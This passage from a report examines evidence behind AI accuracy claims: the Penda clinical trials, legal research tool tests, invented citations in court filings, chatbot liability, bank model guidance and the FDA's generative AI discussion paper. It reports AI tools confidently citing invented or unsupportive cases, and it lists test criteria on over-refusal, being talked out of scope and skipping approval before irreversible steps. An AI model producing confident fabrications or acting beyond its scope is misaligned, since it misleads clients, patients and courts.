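Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 patient visits in which clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Physicians who didn't know about the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and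 one fewer treatment error for every 14. Those figures imply that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about a third of visits and treatment errors in over half.

This result is impressive but calls for some caution. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement could be in record-keeping rather than care. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

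In a later randomized trial of patient outcomes, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and followed them for 14 days. They counted treatment failures, such as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or receiving an inappropriate prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, but the groups had different shares of patients from each clinic. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

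The trial therefore did not show that patients benefited, but it could have missed a smaller benefit because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The model cost about four cents per patient, so if that estimate is right, each avoided failure cost about $8 in model fees. That would be very good value even after adding the cost of running the system.

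The trial's summary describes the tool as safe, but its discussion qualifies that claim. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. With so few events, the data are compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds to nearly a doubling. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Clinicians in the trial also often failed to follow good advice fully. Expert reviewers considered 92% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. In the earlier study, clinicians also left many red alerts unresolved until Penda introduced coaching and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The trial added no such incentives. A hospital that introduces a good tool without coaching or feedback may get less benefit than the tool could provide.

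These results support using AI Consult at Penda and testing it in similar clinics. They don't show what would happen to patients without a clinician, because every patient in these studies saw one. Penda is also better organized than many clinics. Its quality checks may have left less for the AI to improve, but its laboratories and supplies made it easier to act on the advice.

### When equal error rates don't mean equal safety

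Even if software and clinicians make errors equally often, the software's errors could be more dangerous because they are more likely to be repeated. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), which argues for third-party evaluation, reports that users invoke Epic's chart summaries more than 16 million times a month. If one summary in 10,000 contained an error, there would be more than 1,600 faulty summaries a month. Human writers with the same error rate would produce just as many, but different physicians tend to make different mistakes, which gives a colleague a chance to notice them. If everyone who treats a patient reads summaries from the same model, they may all receive the same false statement.

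A hospital may also be unable to change the model. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch evaluation of Epic's discharge tool, notes that Epic selected the model and the researchers could not replace it. But a shared error is easier to fix once someone finds it. Penda reduced inappropriate alerts for all its clinicians by rewriting the instructions, which is much quicker than retraining a hundred people. Finding the error may be harder than fixing it. Duke University (2026) points out that patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but clinical AI tools are largely invisible to them.

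AI can also make errors that clinicians don't expect. In the Kenyan safety review, the model expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level is expected at Nairobi's altitude. A local colleague would be unlikely to make either mistake. An odd error isn't necessarily dangerous, because staff may catch it more easily than a plausible wrong dose. At UCSF, the average AI error and the average physician error had almost the same potential for harm. The AI's narratives were worse overall, probably because they contained more errors. A hospital should therefore compare errors by type and severity, and measure how many of each type its staff catch.

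The last objection is that a weak human baseline can make almost any tool look good. A hospital in Boston can learn very little about its own physicians from an improvement on clinical officers who make treatment errors in half of their visits. The comparison is still the right one for Penda, because those clinicians would otherwise treat the patients alone.

Clinics can also improve on current practice without AI. Before Penda had a language model, it added rule-based reminders to its record system and ran other quality programs alongside them. Within 12 months, adherence to clinical guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Any clinic that hasn't tried such measures could get much of the benefit without a language model, and an AI tool tested there might get credit for improvements that a checklist would also have produced. A fair test would compare staff working as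 they do now, staff with the AI tool and staff with the best simple alternative, and have blinded reviewers mark all three in the same way.

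## Judging accuracy claims in law, finance and customer service

In law, finance and customer service, an AI error usually causes a loss of money, time or reputation, often for someone who did not choose the tool, such as a client, a customer or the other side in a lawsuit. An opposing lawyer may discover an invented case within days, but a false reference in a consultant's report can go unnoticed until an outsider checks the footnotes. The main advantage over medicine is that the AI's answer can usually be checked against a source. A drafted clinical note may be the only record of what a patient said, whereas court opinions, company filings and refund policies remain available for anyone to check. Outsiders can therefore test sellers' claims, and in law they have done so several times.

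### The Stanford test of "hallucination-free" tools

In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, told lawyers, without publishing evidence, that retrieval had largely solved hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

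Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of the companies' products on 202 legal questions in *Hallucination-Free?*. They publicly registered the questions before testing, so they could not later drop the ones the tools answered well. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular court or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers marked every answer by hand. Another marker, who had not seen the first labels, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48.

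An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
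| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Practical Law's was that low because it left most questions without a complete answer. When it did give a complete answer, that answer was wrong or badly sourced nearly half the time. Westlaw's rate was high partly because its answers were longer, which gave them more chances to contain an error. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

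When asked about notable opinions by a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge had decided. LexisNexis could still defend its slogan because its links led to real documents, but Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be free of hallucinations.

The questions deliberately included difficult areas of law, so these rates don't estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday research. The results are also out of date because the companies have since replaced the products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the test came before Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal and LexisNexis's Protégé, yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives the range of 17% to 33% in the present tense. A lawyer choosing a tool today can reuse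 the study's method but needs newer numbers.

### Newer tests of legal tools

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested products that survey the law of all fifty states at once. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food-stamp debts from a person's benefits. The answer key came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend six months compiling. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%.

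Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws, though 69% of its "yes" answers were right. A firm that needs a complete list could start from Westlaw's answers and remove the wrong ones, but it couldn't tell from Lexis+ AI's answers which laws were missing.

Accuracy also depended on how the researchers used the tools. When they asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. The answer key also omitted real laws. The government's lawyers had missed 135 of the 181 laws that STARA, a Stanford research tool, was first marked as having invented. Correcting the key raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%. That 92% isn't comparable with the 58% and 64%, because the researchers, some of whom had helped to build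 STARA, did not recheck all of the commercial tools' errors.

LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes the best evidence in favor of such tools, a test by the evaluation company Vals AI. Three legal research products, ChatGPT, and lawyers working without AI answered the same 210 questions. Markers from law firms and universities graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI tools were accurate on 79% to 81% of questions and the lawyers on 71%. The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question, while the tools took seconds or minutes. A firm that rejects a tool because it is wrong on one question in five may therefore be keeping a slower process that is wrong more often.

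The lawyers did better on about a third of the question types, especially those that required reconciling conflicting cases. The tools were 11 points less accurate on questions covering several states, which fits with the poor results on Afane and colleagues' fifty-state surveys. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part, and a third large supplier, vLex, withdrew before publication. The result therefore provides little evidence about the products most American lawyers already have.

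### Real cases cited for the wrong point

A legal citation can fail because the case does not exist, or because the case is real but does not support the sentence it follows. Magesh and colleagues illustrate the second failure with a true statement, that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, followed by a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, if the database is complete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that reported hallucination rates in law depend on how much of the law the checking database covers, since a real case missing from it looks invented. Checking whether a case supports the point it is cited for takes longer, because someone has to read it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that the reader must also consider the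 date, the jurisdiction and the stage of the proceedings, since a case can say exactly what a brief claims and still have no authority in the court hearing the matter.

AI checkers are much better at catching a wrong case than a wrong page number. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations by replacing the case or changing only the page number within it, then gave 14 model configurations the cited text. They caught 93% to 100% of the replaced cases but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, often accepting a page because it discussed the right topic.

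The more sensitive checkers also raised more false alarms. Suppose a brief has 40 citations and two of them point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 would on average catch 0.7 errors and wrongly flag 1.6 sound citations, while GPT-4o would catch 1.2 and wrongly flag 13. A wrong page is only a stand-in for the errors that matter most, such as citing a case that held the opposite of what the brief claims. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with the test's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the "missed" errors may not have been errors.

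Letting the checker search legal databases helps. In Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), GPT-5 with search tools caught 84% of the errors planted in excerpts from briefs. But it scored only 55% on F1, a measure that also penalizes false alarms. Together, these figures imply that more than half of its flags were wrong.

A good legal research tool should indicate when no available case supports a point. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (the legal rulings a case stands for) belonged in it. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had removed the right holding, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. These were mostly small, cheap models running with little reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. A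 model called Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong holding in 30% of them, but it also rejected the right holding in 26% of the questions that had one. Accepting an answer only when a model of this kind agreed with the best generative model halved the number of wrong citations but sent more questions to a person.

### Invented citations in court filings

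Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely used count of AI errors in court. His *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. By November 23, 2026, the list had 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In October, when the count was 2,203, Demir found that 933 of the cases (42%) included a real authority cited for something it does not support.

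The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline and does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

Part of that decline may be due to cases entering the database late. At the end of 2025, the count was 712, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Without the 2026 cases, the latest total is 944, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grows by a similar proportion, it will reach about 500, more than the first quarter's current count.

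The count also does not give an error rate for any tool. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from the legal software company Clio, divides an earlier count of about 955 American cases by the 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, which gives one in about 41,000. That ratio helps gauge the burden on courts, but the 955 cases leave out every error that nobody caught, as Clio acknowledges, and the 40 million include millions in which nobody used AI.

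Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early versions either were invented or paired a real reference with the wrong name. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one such error at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher one. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, but a firm should retest after an update because error rates can rise from one version to the next.

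Specialist tools have also appeared in these cases. Charlotin's database names CoCounsel in one California case from April 2026, where one cited decision was invented and another misrepresented, and LexisNexis's Protégé in another case, where three cited decisions were invented. In *U.S. v. Farris*, also from April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). A few cases can't show how often these products fail, but they do show that people who use specialist tools still need to check the output.

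Courts hold the person who signed the filing responsible, whatever the software's seller promised. A Texas judge told one lawyer, "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature" (Bloomberg Law, *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes*, 2025). The amounts lawyers must pay vary widely. A federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 (Coale, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*, 2026), and a lawyer in an Alabama case had to pay more than $55,000 toward the other side's legal fees (UIC Law Library, *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, 2026). Without such an order, the other side pays for the time its lawyers spend looking for cases that do not exist.

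### Chatbots and consultants

A company is also responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal held that this did not protect the airline, because a customer has no reason to check one part of a company's website against another.

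Unlike a hospital, an airline can put a price on this kind of error. Suppose a wrong answer about refunds costs C$650 and having an employee answer costs C$8. The chatbot should answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 8 ÷ 650, or about 1.2%. But if only one misled customer in ten makes a claim, the airline's expected cost per wrong answer falls to C$65, and it saves money by letting the chatbot answer even when the chance of error is 12%. Customers bear the rest of the loss, so a seller's claim that a chatbot "pays for itself" may be true for the business even if its customers lose money.

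Consultants' clients face a different problem, because they may not know that anyone used AI. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government, after an academic noticed that the published report cited works that do not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed its use of a language model only in the corrected version. Hale (2026) reports a similar problem at KPMG in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*. Clients can ask consultants to disclose any use of AI and to supply a copy of each cited source with the draft.

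### Company filings and bank models

In finance, checkers can compare many answers with a company's published accounts. A figure can be genuine and still be wrong for the question, for example if it comes from the previous year or the model reads thousands as millions. An earlier Vals AI test, from February 2025, included research in EDGAR, the public database of US company filings. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), Vals AI concluded that AI tools might need to become more accurate and reliable for this task, because it involves many steps and decisions. At 97% accuracy per step, a five-step task is right only 86% of the time. The tested systems are now nearly two years old, so a bank should test current ones on its own questions and check both the final answer and the source of each figure.

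Banks have long had a framework for this kind of testing. Guidance that US supervisors issued in 2011, known as SR 11-7, set four main expectations for any model a bank relied on:

- *Conceptual soundness.* The bank should understand the model's design and data and have reasons to think they suit the purpose. This is hard with a language model whose developer keeps the training data secret.
- *Outcomes analysis.* Staff should compare the model's outputs with what actually happened, such as predicted and actual loan defaults. For a chatbot, they could compare a random sample of answers with the bank's written policies.
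- *Ongoing monitoring.* The bank should keep checking the model as products, customers and markets change.
- *Effective challenge.* People with the expertise and authority to object should review the model independently of those who built it or profit from it.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced this guidance. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes the new version as keeping the core of the old framework while letting banks adapt it to their risks. The new guidance is not binding and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC said that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

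The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own. It therefore covers a conventional statistical model for credit scoring but not a chatbot that explains the score to a customer. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the agencies as calling both kinds of AI "novel and rapidly evolving". *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (Leung, 2026) reports that the agencies plan a separate request for information about AI.

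A seller who advertises a chatbot as "SR 11-7 compliant" is citing withdrawn guidance, and the replacement does not cover the product. Supervisors left generative AI out because it is changing quickly, not because they found that it needs less testing. The four expectations are still a sensible way for a bank to organize its own review.

### Accuracy claims in advertising

A US company that advertises an accuracy figure needs evidence for it, whatever its industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule under a general ban on deceptive business practices, and applied it to AI in its case against Workado. Workado sold software that guessed whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Random guessing would score 50% on average. The FTC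 also alleged that Workado told customers it had developed the tool with blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the model had been trained or adjusted only to classify academic writing.

The FTC's final order, approved on August 28, 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims about its detection products without competent and reliable evidence, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*.

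The order binds only Workado, and the FTC does not approve other companies' figures in advance, so the absence of a complaint does not mean an advertised rate has been verified. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) adds that the standard of evidence for AI claims is still developing and will probably require information about both testing and training. As with the Texas settlement with Pieces, the case shows that buyers can reasonably ask how a vendor measured its advertised rate and on what kind of material. Workado's customers could have found the problem by running a few hundred of their own texts through the software.

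### Contracts and insurance

A contract can turn an advertised figure into a promise, but the promise's value depends on how the figure is defined. After the Stanford test, LexisNexis wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". A warranty in those words would not help a firm that received a real case cited for the wrong point. The contract should therefore define the rate carefully. It should also state what the supplier owes if the product misses that rate, because a refund of the subscription fee would cover little of a $55,000 bill for an opponent's legal costs.

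Insurance may not cover losses from an AI's errors. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps in coverage. The growth is less dramatic than it sounds, because ChatGPT did not exist in 2021 and the starting number must have been small. The gaps in coverage matter more to a business about to deploy a chatbot. It should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers a customer's loss from a wrong answer.

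## Preparing evidence for the US Food and Drug Administration

In law and business, buyers, researchers and courts have mostly tested accuracy claims after the products went on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence for many medical devices, including some software, before they are sold. But much of the language-model software that hospitals buy falls outside the agency's review. A buyer should first find out whether the FDA has reviewed the product, and for what use.

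### Which software the FDA reviews

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whatever technology it contains. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI [generative AI] as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions. The agency does not regulate a model used to draft appointment reminders, but it may regulate the same model when it is used to recommend a drug.

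Congress exempted several kinds of software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One exemption covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
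3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The third criterion rules out software that advises patients. The fourth is the hardest for a language model to meet. A model can write a convincing explanation for almost any recommendation, but a physician can check the recommendation only if the software shows the laboratory results and guideline passages behind it. Software for emergencies tends to fail the fourth criterion because nobody has time to check.

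The FDA relaxed its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A tool that names the one antibiotic that suits a patient could therefore avoid review.

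Documentation tools often avoid review under other Cures Act exemptions, which cover software for administrative support and for keeping patient records, provided that it does not interpret the records for diagnosis or treatment. Suppliers can often argue that these exemptions cover a program that drafts notes or summaries, since it recommends nothing. But Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies to reconsider that view if their documentation tools also generate clinical content. A tool that adds a diagnosis the doctor never voiced is more likely to fall outside the exemptions than one that records only what people said.

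The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Staying outside that space is legal, and it lets hospitals adopt low-risk tools quickly. It also means the FDA has probably not checked the hallucination rate of a typical note-drafting product. A seller who calls such a product "FDA-compliant" may mean only that the device rules don't apply to it.

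### What device makers submit today

Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices go through De Novo review. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance for AI-enabled devices, with recommendations on design, development and documentation. Its main demands are easiest to see with a conventional product, such as software that flags possible strokes on brain scans:

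- *Intended use.* The maker states what the software does, for which patients, and who uses it where. "Alerts a specialist to a suspected stroke" needs different evidence from "diagnoses stroke".
- *Performance testing.* The maker tests the software on cases that played no part in its development, and reports the uncertainty in the results.
- *Subgroup results.* Suppose the software catches 92 of 100 strokes, made up of 78 of 80 on newer scanners and 14 of 20 on older ones. A hospital with old scanners should expect it to catch about 70%, not 92%.
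- *Labeling.* Users need to know how the maker tested the software, how well it did and when not to use it.
- *A plan for changes.* In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future updates, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can release those updates without a new submission.

A hospital can look up a cleared device's public summary and compare the intended use with its own plans. The clearance does not certify a hallucination rate or cover other uses of the same software.

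The evidence behind a reliability claim may be limited. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has observed that makers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behavior in changing real-world conditions. Language models make this problem worse because users can ask them almost anything. When the FDA consulted its advisory committee about generative AI in November 2024, members wanted submissions to include the setting of use and estimates of uncertainty for both the data and the model, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

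### Has the FDA cleared a generative AI device?

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none with generative AI. Innolitics, however, reports that on December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared a device from UpDoc that contains a language model (clearance number K253281).

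The most likely explanation is that the two sources define a generative AI device differently. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface around a "deterministic protocol", with a clinician supervising. Such a protocol is a set of fixed rules that always gives the same output for the same input. If the rules make the medical decision and the language model only talks to the patient, an official could reasonably leave the product out of a count of generative AI devices. The FDA would then have cleared a device that contains a language model, but no device in which the model generates the medical advice.

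UpDoc is therefore a useful precedent for a narrow, supervised product but a poor one for an open-ended medical chatbot. Buyers also shouldn't treat the FDA's "breakthrough" designation or participation in its TEMPO pilot as clearance or authorization to sell. The designation speeds up review, and the FDA has granted it to several generative AI tools, including two for interpreting chest X-rays and drafting reports. TEMPO lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization.

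### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper on how it might evaluate these devices. The agency says on its web page for the paper that the document is not guidance, even in draft, and does not specify what evidence it will expect in future submissions. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. A seller who claims to "meet the FDA's 2026 requirements for generative AI" is therefore citing requirements that don't exist. The paper is still the best indication of what the agency may ask for.

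Under the approach in the paper, makers would test the final product as people use it, not just the underlying model. An AI laboratory's benchmark score for its model would not replace tests of the product a hospital installs.

The required evidence would increase along two axes of risk. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause.

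Software that only gives information can still be high-risk. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics lists them, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on adjusting insulin is high-risk. Software that acts alone also varies in risk. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, for example, is less dangerous than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Suppliers could not lower their risk rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. The FDA would also consider how a conversation develops, because a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do. Tools for patients might rank higher than tools for clinicians because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. Sending everyone or too few people to the emergency department would count as a failure.

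Makers would begin with large-scale tests that involve no patient care, and choose whichever of the ten benchmarking elements are relevant to their product. This table condenses Innolitics' summary of the elements.

| Element | Examples of what a test would examine |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Does it advise urgent care soon enough, without false reassurance or needless alarm? |
| Staying within scope | Can a user talk it into other tasks? Does it refuse too much? |
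| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | Is it falsely confident about disputed or outdated information? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it know current guidelines and drug interactions? |
| Gathering information | Does it ask follow-up questions before settling on a diagnosis? |
| Working with numbers | Does it convert units correctly and notice implausible values? |
| Communication | Can patients understand it? Does it encourage people to trust it too much? |
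| Reliability | Do repeated or reworded questions get consistent answers? |
| Subgroup performance | Does it work for different dialects, accents and reading levels? |
| Agentic skills | When it carries out multi-step tasks, does it stop for human approval before irreversible steps? |

A low hallucination rate would cover only a small part of this list. A supplier also couldn't do well with a product that declines most questions, because refusing too much counts as a failure.

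A low expected calibration error would not be enough evidence for the calibration element either, because the product could still confidently recommend a dose that a new guideline has withdrawn. To test for this, a maker could collect questions whose accepted answer changed recently and questions on which experts disagree, then record how often the product gives a confident wrong answer, expresses uncertainty or refers the question to a clinician.

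The FDA recognizes that public benchmarks can be contaminated, saturated or unrepresentative. It is considering whether independent organizations could run the tests and maintain the datasets, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If several makers used the same private test, reviewers could compare their products directly.

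**Five kinds of clinical confirmation.** Benchmarks can't show everything about clinical use, so makers would add one or more of these, in increasing order of rigor and patient exposure:

1. *Retrospective evaluation* runs the product on data from past patients, who can't answer its follow-up questions.
2. *Shadow deployment* runs it on live cases but hides its outputs from the people providing care. This tests it on current data without showing how staff would respond.
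3. *Standardized patient interactions* use trained actors, which tests the conversation but not how sick people behave.
4. *Clinician adjudication* has clinicians judge its work on real cases.
5. *A prospective study* follows what happens when people use it, sometimes with random assignment.

The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. But for a patient chatbot, the first two methods would miss the problem found in the Oxford trial, where models did well alone but much worse with real users.

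In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a device-regulation specialist argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She sees a more basic gap in the FDA's failure to discuss how makers should set the design requirements behind their pass marks. For example, a maker that promises 95% accuracy in advance also needs a reason to think that 95% is enough.

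The people who grade the outputs would have to be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer. The FDA says this would also apply to language models used as graders, which suggests it is open to AI graders. Innolitics, which has promoted them since 2024, suggests that people could grade 1,000 reports and use those to train an AI grader for another 9,000. This could make large tests affordable. But the company's own proposal aimed for acceptance rates above 95%. A grader that is wrong on even 3% of outputs can't confirm a 1% error rate unless people also check samples of its work.

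Many clinical questions have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the device with either a panel's consensus or "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a device passes. Suppose the median clinician gets 6% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. If three such clinicians make mistakes independently, their majority vote is wrong about 1% of the time. A device with a 5% error rate would make slightly fewer errors than the median clinician but about five times as many as the panel. The median is the fairer comparison if patients would otherwise see one ordinary clinician, although a buyer should check that the clinicians in the comparison had their usual information and time.

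The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. It adds that expensive studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The consultancy would benefit if more products reached the market, but its argument has merit. No affordable premarket study could establish an error rate of 1 in 100,000, so evidence about very rare errors has to come from products in use.

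This trade puts more of the risk on the first patients. Monitoring works only if someone notices the errors, and an omission from a summary may go unnoticed for months. The trade therefore makes most sense when errors are easy to detect and correct before they cause serious harm. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

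The developer of the AI model underlying a medical device may update the model without the device maker's involvement. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes and which ones should require its permission. It also proposes a voluntary "master file", in which a model developer could confidentially give the agency details such as training data sources, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. The device maker could refer to this file but would still have to prove that its product works. The FDA concedes that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

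### Two products on the two axes

One hypothetical product drafts discharge summaries from the record for a physician to edit and sign. Another tells people with diabetes how much long-acting insulin to take at home each evening. The FDA has not said which evidence goes with each part of its grid, so the table shows what a cautious maker might prepare.

| | Discharge summarizer | Insulin adviser |
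|---|---|---|
| Is it a device? | Possibly not, if it only summarizes | Almost certainly |
| Activity | Gives information to a physician | Directs a patient's action |
| Harm from a wrong output | Usually limited, occasionally serious | Potentially fatal |
| Most relevant benchmarks | Accuracy, omissions, consistency, subgroups | Numbers, emergencies, deferral, scope |
| Clinical confirmation | Past records, then shadow deployment | Past records and actors, then a prospective study |
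| Comparator | Physicians' own summaries | Clinicians adjusting doses for similar patients |

The same error rate would have very different consequences for these products. If 1% of drafted discharge summaries contain a serious error and physicians catch eight in every ten of those errors, two of every 1,000 summaries will enter the record with one. If 1% of the insulin doses are seriously wrong, a patient who asks every evening will get, on average, three or four wrong doses a year that nobody has checked.

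The summarizer's maker could run a blinded study comparing the tool's summaries with physicians' summaries, like the one at UCSF. The maker should also measure how many errors physicians catch when they edit the tool's summaries, because the low-risk rating depends on their review.

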